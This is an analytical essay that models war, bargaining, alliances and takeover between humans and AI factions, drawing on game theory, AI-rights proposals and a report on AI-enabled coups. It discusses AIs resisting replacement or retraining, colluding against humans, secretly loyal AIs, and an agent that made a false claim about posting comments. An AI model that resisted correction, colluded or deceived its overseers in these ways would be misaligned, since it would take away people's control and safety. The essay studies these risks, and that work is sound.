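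The proposals for similarity are more speculative. Goldstein suggests setting aside a territory such as Antarctica for an AI state, so that both sides would have a border to defend or respect. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion to publish "price lists" for military actions. Under such a list, each human city might be matched with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if AIs attacked the city. This would create a focal point without making AIs more like us, but it would work only if the AIs cared about losing those computers.

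The argument for letting AIs participate in politics draws on research suggesting that democracies almost never go to war with one another. But if democracies keep the peace because voters don't want to die in wars, AI voters with backup copies might be less cautious. A better reason to include AIs is that shared courts and elections could help humans and AIs keep their agreements, but only as long as the stronger side continues to abide by them.

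### What a leader changes

Goldstein's analysis doesn't depend on how the AI side is organised, which is reasonable for working out whether a deal exists. But somebody also has to negotiate the deal and make sure the group's members comply with it.

A leader makes a group more dangerous by mobilising its members. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a mob of twenty facing a man with six bullets. The mob could overpower him, but only if its members coordinated, since nobody wants to be among the first six to be shot. If a leader raised the AI side's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, the bargaining range would move from 0.2–0.4 to 0.5–0.7, and people would have to give up more for peace.

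People might still prefer to face a group with a leader. Suppose an AI group has 20 members, any one of which could break an agreement. As in the first example, war is worth 0.3 to humans. A deal gives them 0.4 if every member complies, but only 0.2 if at least one does not:

| Chance that each member complies | Chance that all 20 comply | Value of the deal to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.22 |
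| 99% | 82% | 0.36 |

If a leader can raise each member's reliability from 90% to 99%, humans should accept the deal instead of fighting. The loose group can't make up for its unreliability by offering better terms, because even 0.5, the most it could offer, would be worth only 0.24 to humans.

These figures assume that members decide independently. If they were copies of one model that always decided alike, all 20 would comply 90% of the time, even without a leader. A loose group of copies could therefore be a more reliable partner than a loose group of different models, although if one copy broke the deal, all the others would break it at the same time.

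Civil wars suggest that divided opponents are an obstacle to peace. The political scientist David Cunningham found in 2006 that civil wars last longer when more parties can block a settlement. In Northern Ireland, the Real IRA, which had split from the Provisional IRA, killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement. The agreement survived, so one group of defectors doesn't always destroy a deal.

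Division may help a movement win concessions. In 2011 the political scientist Kathleen Cunningham found that governments conceded more often to divided self-determination movements than to united ones, but that concessions to united movements were more likely to end the dispute. A government facing a divided movement may hope to win over the moderates without satisfying everyone. It could try the same with a loose group of AIs if some members wanted much less than others.

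The agents in the Hugging Face incident would have made poor negotiating partners because none could make an agreement on behalf of the whole group. Even a digitally signed promise would have bound only the agent that signed it.

A leader doesn't always make peace more likely, however. Fearon notes that some leaders order wars because they gain from them while soldiers and citizens suffer, though his model leaves such cases out. An AI leader might similarly lose nothing when people delete the agents it commands. Powell describes how factions on the same side can fight because they can't commit to sharing power at home, even though the side as a whole would gain from peace.

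The period when a group is becoming organised is also dangerous. People who see a loose group choosing an effective leader may expect the group's power to grow, and attack before that happens. It would help if the group could show that its leader was able to restrain the members before being able to mobilise them.

### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some of the legal rights that corporations have. AIs could make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm). Like Goldstein's argument about war, the proposal concerns AIs whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is moderate. Moderate power here means that people can't reliably control the AIs, but the AIs would also risk a great deal in a war.

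Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, which gives the AI reason to resist. The company gets most of the benefit from the replacement, but anyone who might help the company risks retaliation. The human side can therefore be divided too, and a government's promise of peace is unreliable if companies remain free to break it.

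Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following game, in which the AIs' payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, as well as using violence.

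Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Giving them only basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, would help in some cases. Suppose that, with these protections, AIs that obeyed exploitative humans got a payoff of 1,500 and the humans got 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and the humans would rather exploit them than leave them alone and get 3,000. But if attacking a peaceful opponent yielded only 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give up enough to keep the AIs obedient and still have more than 3,000 left. Humans would also always be tempted to withdraw the protections, because they lose whatever the AIs gain.

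Both parties can gain from a contract. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for time on someone's computers. Without a court, each party would be tempted to take what the other provided and give nothing in return. If a court makes a party that cheats provide what it owes, both do better by keeping the bargain.

The two sides can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the loser would have no court in which to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead expect the prospect of many small, profitable trades to make war unattractive. Suppose, using invented figures, that peace without trade is worth 3,000 to each side and attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000. If trade gives each side 300 a year and has a 90% chance each year of continuing for another, it is worth 300/(1 − 0.9) = 3,000 to each. Peace with trade is then worth 6,000, so attacking is no longer worthwhile.

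If the chance of another year of trade is only 80%, trade is worth 1,500 and peace is worth 4,500, so attacking is again the better choice. AIs that expect their developer to replace them soon would have less reason to keep the peace.

Trade also doesn't remove the fear of attack, because a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks still gets nothing. With the higher figure of 6,000, each side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to stay peaceful too. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their best case is this kind of coordination game. They argue that granting AIs legal rights would signal that people intended to cooperate, and that successful trades would build trust.

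Fearon describes a similar predicament between two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Trade would give each some reason not to shoot, since the survivor would lose a trading partner. That reason is stronger when the partner is harder to replace.

Individual contracts have an advantage over a peace treaty because AIs would not need a leader to sign for them all. But courts would need to know which agent had made a promise, so they would face the problem of counting AIs that Arbel and colleagues try to solve.

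### Objections to giving AIs rights

The most obvious objection is that AIs could use their earnings to prepare for war, by buying computing power to improve themselves or paying people to support them. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to AIs that people can easily control, or to AIs so powerful that they don't need our cooperation. For AIs in between, they argue, war is practically certain without rights, so granting rights couldn't make war more likely and would at worst delay it.

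A delay could still do harm if the AIs became much stronger in the meantime. Suppose rights reduce the chance of war from 90% to 40% but make it one and a half times as destructive. If a war without rights would do 100 units of damage, the expected damage falls from 90 to 60. But if rights only reduce the chance of war from 10% to 8%, the expected damage rises from 10 to 12. The reply is much more convincing if we accept that war is nearly certain without rights. That near-certainty follows from the payoffs they choose, and they acknowledge that other games might describe the situation instead.

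Rights could also cause the kind of power shift that leads to preventive war. In the two-period example, humans could get at most 1.2 from peace and expected 1.3 from war. Trade worth more than 0.1 in the second period could make up the difference, but only if humans kept most of the gain. If the AI side could dictate terms by then, it would leave humans with nothing in that period, however much trade produced. Salib and Goldstein suggest withdrawing the rights of AIs that use their resources to become more dangerous. Courts would have to detect such preparations and still be able to enforce their rulings.

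Another objection is that trade protects people only while AIs need something from them. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could find work even if AIs were better at everything, for the same reason that agent A gained from working with the slower agent B in the earlier example. An AI might have people maintain its computers so that it could spend its time on more valuable work.

An AI can profit from trading with people, but it might profit more from taking their resources. If a person's work was worth 10 to an AI, but the energy and land that the person needed would be worth 15 to it, the AI would gain 5 overall by taking them. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in such cases, but they expect these cases to be rarer than many people think, partly because a very capable AI might find new sources of energy. That is possible, but people would be relying on the AI to find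 those sources before it decided that the existing supply was worth fighting for.

People would also have to choose carefully when to grant the rights. Granting them too early would strengthen AIs that developers could still control, but if people waited too long, an AI might already have concluded that it should attack. Choosing the moment requires measurements of AI capabilities that Goldstein considers unreliable.

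People may not need to bargain with AIs. An AI that shared our aims would have no reason to fight us, and one willing to be corrected would not regard retraining as an attack. Developers might also control AIs with different aims by restricting their access and watching what they do. Salib and Goldstein agree that it might be wise to ban AIs with dangerous aims until developers know how to make them safe, but doubt that governments could enforce the ban.

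The proposal is best understood as a fallback in case alignment and control both fail. Even as a fallback, it could reduce the incentive to work on either. A company that earned money by trading with a partly misaligned AI might be slower to correct it, and an AI with its own property could pay people to oppose the correction.

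## Several AI factions and their alliances with humans

AIs might form several factions that disagree with one another and with humans, rather than fight a war against humans as a single side. People could then ally with one faction against another, or the factions could ally against people. Whether this division makes people safer depends largely on which parties can make lasting deals.

### Dividing 100 among three

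Suppose humans and two AI groups, A and B, have to divide 100 units of computing power, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. A and B might start by taking 50 each and leaving humans with nothing. Humans can then offer A 60 and keep 40, which is better for both humans and A. B, now with nothing, can offer humans 50 and keep 50. That leaves A with nothing, but it can win B back by offering it 55.

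No division would end this. A division is secure only if every pair already has at least 100 between them, because a pair with less could take 100 and both do better. There are three pairs, so their totals would have to add up to at least 300. But each party belongs to two pairs, so adding the totals counts every share twice and always gives 200. Even an equal split fails, because any two parties have only about 67 between them.

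This assumes that changing partners destroys no computing power. If overturning a division destroyed a third of it, any two parties would have only about 67 left to share, so they would gain nothing by overturning an equal split. If it destroyed less than that, no division would be secure.

Humans benefit from this instability while it lasts, since a party that has been left out can always make someone a better offer. But one of the deals might become permanent. If each pair were equally likely to make the permanent deal, and split the 100 equally, humans would get 33 on average but have a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. If getting nothing means extinction, that risk matters more than the average.

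### When the weakest party matters

The parties may also differ in strength. Suppose that an alliance prevails if it has more than half of the total:

| A | B | Humans | Who can prevail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 20 | Any two together |
| 55 | 30 | 15 | A alone |

In the first row, humans have less than half of A's strength, but any alliance they join will win. They may even be the most attractive partner for both A and B, because they would take a smaller share than the other AI faction would. If allies divide the 100 in proportion to their strength, A gets 56 by allying with B and 69 by allying with humans, while B gets 44 with A and 64 with humans.

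In the second row, nobody needs humans, because A can dictate terms even if the others unite. Humans keep all their influence as A grows from 45 to 50, then lose all of it once A passes 50. B and humans therefore have a reason to stop A before it passes 50, much as a declining side has a reason to fight a preventive war.

Humans can also lose their influence without anyone growing stronger. If A and B can make a binding agreement that humans can't join, they can divide the 100 and leave humans with nothing. Even if humans then offered A 99, its agreement with B would prevent it from accepting.

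A milder version of this problem is more likely. Suppose A thinks B is 95% likely to keep a promise to let A have 50, but humans are only 60% likely to keep a promise. B's offer is then worth 47.5 to A, so humans have to promise A about 80 to compete. If A thought humans were less than 47.5% likely to keep their word, even a promise of the full 100 would not be enough. AIs that could inspect one another's code or merge their goals, as Dai suggests, would have this advantage over us. Courts that enforced human promises to AIs would reduce that advantage.

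### Allies that turn on each other

Allies who defeat a shared rival may then turn on each other. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) studies struggles among three rulers who can remove one another from power. It begins with a 2008 model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in which the stronger side always wins. With strengths of 45, 35 and 20, any two parties could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove its ally. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three remain. If the three parties were humans and two AI factions, humans would be safe from an alliance of the factions because the weaker faction couldn't trust the stronger.

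Polborn and Polborn make two changes to this model. The stronger side will probably win but can lose, and one party can attack another without an ally. The third party can then join either side or stay out. An attacker with strength *a* beats a defender with strength *d* with probability *a*^α/(*a*^α + *d*^α), where a higher α makes strength matter more and luck less. In peace, each party gets a share equal to its strength. If allies fight each other, the last one left gets everything.

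With α = 2, the formula gives the following chances. In each case, after the victory, the stronger ally would do better by attacking its partner than by sharing with it.

| Alliance | Chance of beating the third party | Weaker ally's chance against its partner | Weaker ally's expected share | Its share in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against humans | 94% | 38% | 35.5 | 35 |
| A and humans against B | 78% | 16% | 12.8 | 20 |
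| B and humans against A | 60% | 25% | 14.7 | 20 |

Humans should refuse both of the alliances open to them. But B does slightly better by joining A against humans than by staying at peace, even though it knows A will attack it afterwards. A gains much more. Its expected share rises from 45 to 59, while humans' falls from 20 to 6.

B's gain is small and disappears if strength matters a little more. With α = 3, B would expect only 31.5 from the alliance and would refuse. There would still be a war, because A could now gain by attacking B alone. Humans would then expect 10.5 if they stayed out, 10.2 if they helped B and 7 if they helped A, so even with their best option they would lose almost half of their share.

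If strength matters a great deal, a middle-strength AI faction, B, may be able to drag humans, the weakest party, into a war with the strongest faction, A. Humans would refuse to plan an attack on A with B, but if B attacked anyway, they might do better by helping B than by waiting to face A alone. Polborn and Polborn find that most trios are unstable, and that stable ones require large differences in strength and an intermediate amount of luck.

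They compare some of these results with the alliance of Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus in ancient Rome. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC, and Antony did not intervene. Octavian then defeated Antony. Antony might have done better to defend Lepidus, even though he didn't need him at the time.

The parties in this model can't make binding agreements or offer one another concessions to avoid a fight. Humans may be in danger at both extremes. If A and B can make binding agreements, they can divide what they take from humans. If they can't, each may still accept a risky fight with the other later in exchange for a good chance of removing humans now.

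### When a moderate party makes war more likely

If the parties disagree over a common rule instead of a division of resources, adding a third party can leave no settlement that all of them prefer to conflict, even where two parties would have had one. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) showed this for disputes among states.

Suppose humans and two AI factions, A and B, disagree about how freely AIs may improve themselves, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (without limits). Humans want 0, A wants 50 and B wants 100. All three are equally strong, the winner of a war sets the rule, and fighting is as bad for each party as moving the rule 10 points away from what it wants.

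If only humans and B were involved, each would expect to lose 60 points in a war, 50 from the rule's average distance from its goal and 10 from the fighting. Humans would accept any rule up to 60 and B any rule of at least 40, so they could agree on anything from 40 to 60. But with A present, each could instead fight an opponent whose victory would be less bad for it. If humans fight A and lose, the rule will be 50, not 100. They expect to lose 25 + 10 = 35 points by fighting A, so they would rather fight than accept a rule above 35. For the same reason, B would rather fight A than accept a rule below 65, so no rule satisfies both humans and B.

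Peace may still be possible if everyone expects the third party to step in. If humans attacked A, B would expect to end up 75 points from its goal by staying out, but would lose only 60 by joining in. If all three fought, humans would also lose 60, which is worse than accepting a rule of 50. In this example, the threat of B's intervention protects A. Gallop finds that such threats don't always work, so three parties can go to war even if they know everything about one another and could enforce any agreement.

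This doesn't apply if the parties are only dividing a good and war would do each of them some harm, since Gallop shows that a peaceful division is then always possible. A dispute over computing power, which can be divided, may therefore be easier to settle than one over whether AIs may improve themselves, where the same rule has to apply to everyone.

### Do rivals protect people?

The case for dividing AIs into factions is that each would have a reason to watch the others. Suppose faction A invites faction B to join a plot that has a 50% chance of giving B 50 units. The invitation is worth 25 units to B, so humans could outbid A by offering 30 to anyone who reports a plot. Drexler's measures against collusion would help by making it harder for A to approach B safely. But the offer works only if B believes that humans will deliver the reward and won't turn on B once A is gone.

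There is little evidence about whether AIs with opposed aims would report one another. In the AI Village, Claude Opus 4.8 checked DeepSeek's claim to have posted comments and found it false, though the two were not competing for power. None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident is known to have alerted a human, but most were copies of one model with the same problem, so they were hardly rivals. A direct test would give agents from two developers conflicting objectives, let one discover that the other was breaking a rule, and vary what it could gain by reporting or keeping quiet.

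The evidence about human alliances is better, but mixed. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence between the British and French empires, partly because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. It still had to give up territory to both. Other weak parties did much worse. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it ceded a vast area south of the Great Lakes, including the lands of Native nations that had fought on its side, in a treaty that did not mention them. A century later, European powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part.

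These European powers remained rivals and later fought terrible wars against one another. They didn't need to trust one another very much, or to share any goal beyond avoiding a fight over a particular piece of land. AI factions could likewise agree on who gets which power stations while competing fiercely over everything else. Even two AI groups that are hostile to each other could therefore make a deal at our expense.

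People could also suffer if the factions failed to make a deal. Two AI groups that attacked each other's power supplies would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, even if neither wanted to harm people.

Gallop cites data on militarised disputes between states, in which 15% of those with more than two parties became wars, compared with 2% of those with only two. This doesn't establish that adding parties causes war, since a dispute that is already serious is more likely to draw others in. But the data give no support to the hope that having more rivals will by itself keep the peace.

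### One superintelligence or several?

So far we have assumed that several AI groups would exist at once, but the first AI to become powerful enough might disable the others before they could defend themselves. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether we should expect one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) or several, and which would be safer for us.

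Their basic model compares three lengths of time. The first AI prepares an attack, and a second AI, which starts later, prepares a defence. The first AI ends up alone if its attack takes less time than the second AI's delay and defence combined. The following table uses figures from their examples and treats them as days:

| Second AI's delay | Time to prepare a defence | Time to prepare an attack | Result |
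|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 6 | The attack comes on day 6, long before the defence on day 63, so one AI remains |
| 15 | 3 | 30 | The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack on day 30, so both remain |

They then imagine someone who is confident that the delay would be several months and that attack and defence would each take days. The probabilities they assign to this person imply at least a 92% chance that only one AI remains. This figure illustrates how the model works and isn't a forecast, since nobody has measured any of these times. If developers were only days apart, more than one AI could easily remain.

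An AI might also decide not to attack, especially if failure would lead to retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than staying peaceful, it should attack whenever it has any chance of success. It should be more cautious if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, because a rival may already be preparing to attack it. Having more rivals also lowers its chance of disabling them all. An AI with a 90% chance of disabling each of five independent rivals has only a 59% chance of disabling all five.

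Ignorance promotes peace in this model, whereas uncertainty about who would win was a cause of war in the bargaining model. The results differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs can't bargain. If no deal is possible, each AI can only decide whether to attack, and doubt about success is a reason not to. If the AIs could bargain, knowing more about each other's strength would help them find terms that both preferred to fighting.

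Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one. In their example, each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, so humanity would have roughly a 10% chance of a safe outcome if there were only one. If there were many, about a tenth would side with humans, and humans might also be useful allies to some of the others.

This argument depends on the AIs' values being largely independent. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of being on our side, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. But if they all came from the same training method and turned out alike, the chance would still be 10%. One friendly AI might also be too weak to protect us. In the example with strengths of 55, 30 and 15, A could dictate terms even if B were entirely devoted to human welfare.

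They acknowledge that persistent war between AIs could make having several AIs more dangerous than having one. Suppose people have a 10% chance of a good outcome with one AI, and a 30% chance with several if they avoid such a war. If war would leave people with no chance, several AIs are safer only if the probability of war is below two thirds. That limit would be much lower if having several AIs improved people's chances less.

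Even if several superintelligences would be safer than one, encouraging more developers to build them may be unwise. Having more developers would probably shorten the time between the arrival of rival AIs, but it would also make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to find and disable them in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more confident about measures that make defence easier, such as tools that automatically find and repair software flaws. These measures would also help people defend themselves.

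### Commitments that AIs could make

AIs might be able to make promises that people can't, for example by handing a decision to a program that others can inspect. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) explains why this ability could lead to either agreement or conflict.

His model has two AIs and two phases. In the first phase, each AI can commit to a program for bargaining, gather information about the other's commitments, or take time to prepare. The second phase begins once each knows which program the other has chosen. The AIs then make demands according to these programs. If one demands 50% of a resource and the other accepts the remaining 50%, they divide it. If one has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, they can't both be satisfied, so each does whatever it planned to do if bargaining failed, such as leaving the resource alone or going to war.

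A program can base its actions on the program it faces. For example, it could demand everything from an opponent that is certain to give way, and otherwise insist on half. Conditional commitments like this can make cooperation possible. An AI could promise to disarm if and only if its rival had made the same promise. If each could verify the other's program, neither would have to disarm first without knowing whether the other would follow.

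The ability to make binding commitments also gives each AI a reason to commit to a high demand before the other does. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of what they are bargaining over. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

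Suppose that two flexible AIs would divide 100 equally, and that an AI committed to 60 gets it if the other is flexible. If both commit, they fight and end up with 20 each:

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A commits to 60 | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

With these invented figures, A should commit if it thinks the chance that B will commit is less than one third, and the same applies to B. If each thinks the other will probably stay flexible, both will commit and be worse off. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AIs would predict each other accurately enough to avoid this.

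An AI makes itself easier to pressure if it looks at another AI's commitment before choosing its own, even though looking first seems sensible. If A knows that B will look and then accept whatever is left, A can safely demand 60 out of 100, and B gets 40 where it might have had 50. B may therefore choose not to look, so that A gains nothing by committing early. A can do the same, and each may then lock in a demand without knowing the other's.

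The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AIs to be able to make "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, the AIs could agree to simulate a war if bargaining fails and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. In the example above, the two committed AIs would then divide the full 100 instead of the 40 that a real war would leave. But an AI may demand more if it knows that failure won't lead to a real war, so the other AI may refuse to take part unless it can verify that the demands haven't changed.

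A simulated war would be far better than a real one for people living near the data centres. But "all parties" here means only those negotiating. A and B could settle every dispute peacefully and still leave humans with nothing, as in the three-party game. DiGiovanni's model has only two AIs, so we can't use it to predict whether they would include anyone else. It also leaves out private information and developers' choices.

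Those choices could matter because developers might be able to commit AIs to leaving humans a share. Suppose A verifiably cannot accept any division that gives humans less than 30. B can no longer join A in taking everything, so it has to leave humans at least 30 or make a deal with humans instead. One such commitment is enough in a game with three parties. But a third AI group could join B and ignore A's commitment if the two were strong enough.

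Nobody has observed AIs bargaining with commitments of this kind over anything important. The models show that bargaining can fail even between capable AIs, but not how often it would. Researchers could learn more by letting current agents choose bargaining programs, varying how long the programs take to verify, and counting how often both sides commit to incompatible demands.

### Factions along human lines

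AI factions might also follow existing divisions among people. The agents of one company might compete with those of another, or two states might each have an army of AIs. This could be dangerous even if the AIs had no political aims of their own, since they could be highly organised in serving one side of a human conflict.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, describes the most worrying version. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. A leader who could replace them with obedient AIs would no longer need their support. If a plot requires 100 officers, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the plot has a 13% chance of staying secret. If copies of one AI model held all 100 posts and always decided alike, that chance would rise to 98%.

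Forethought identifies three dangers:

- Open loyalty. A head of state might insist that military AIs obey the commander-in-chief. If developers train the AIs to obey both the leader and the law, without specifying which comes first, they may carry out illegal orders.
- Secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell its AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually, an army might buy AIs that seemed to obey the state but really obeyed him.
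- Exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into other people's military systems.

These dangers could arise even if AIs never organised themselves, because a person at the top could design the hierarchy, assign the roles and give the orders. The experiments in which agents played managers and specialists are therefore more relevant here than to whether AIs would organise themselves. They show that agents can work within a structure someone gives them, but not that agents could run an army or that people would let them.

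Forethought thinks a coup is considerably more likely if one AI project is far ahead of the rest, but still a serious risk if several companies are equally capable. It recommends that governments buy military AIs from several independent suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. This is another argument for dividing AIs, but its purpose is to protect people from one another.

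Buying military AIs from several suppliers does little to prevent a coup if all the AIs obey the same head of state. Having several suppliers may also be too little protection if the AIs only refuse to take part. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. If three suppliers each provide a third of a country's military AIs and one third joins a coup, the other two thirds could defeat it, but only if they act. Developers would have to decide in advance when their AIs should resist and on whose authority, and an AI ready to fight other parts of the army creates its own risks.

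The evidence for these scenarios comes from the many coups people have staged and from experiments in which researchers trained AI models to hide a behaviour until a particular signal appeared. The experiments make secret loyalties plausible. But nobody has observed an AI workforce carry out a coup, and Forethought's scenarios assume systems much more capable than those that existed when it published the report.

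The scenarios also complicate the idea that an AI with human values would be on our side. An AI that faithfully helped one general stage a coup might be a disaster for everyone else. The general might not be safe either, because the AIs that helped him could have been pretending to be loyal. Forethought warns that they might later seize power for themselves.
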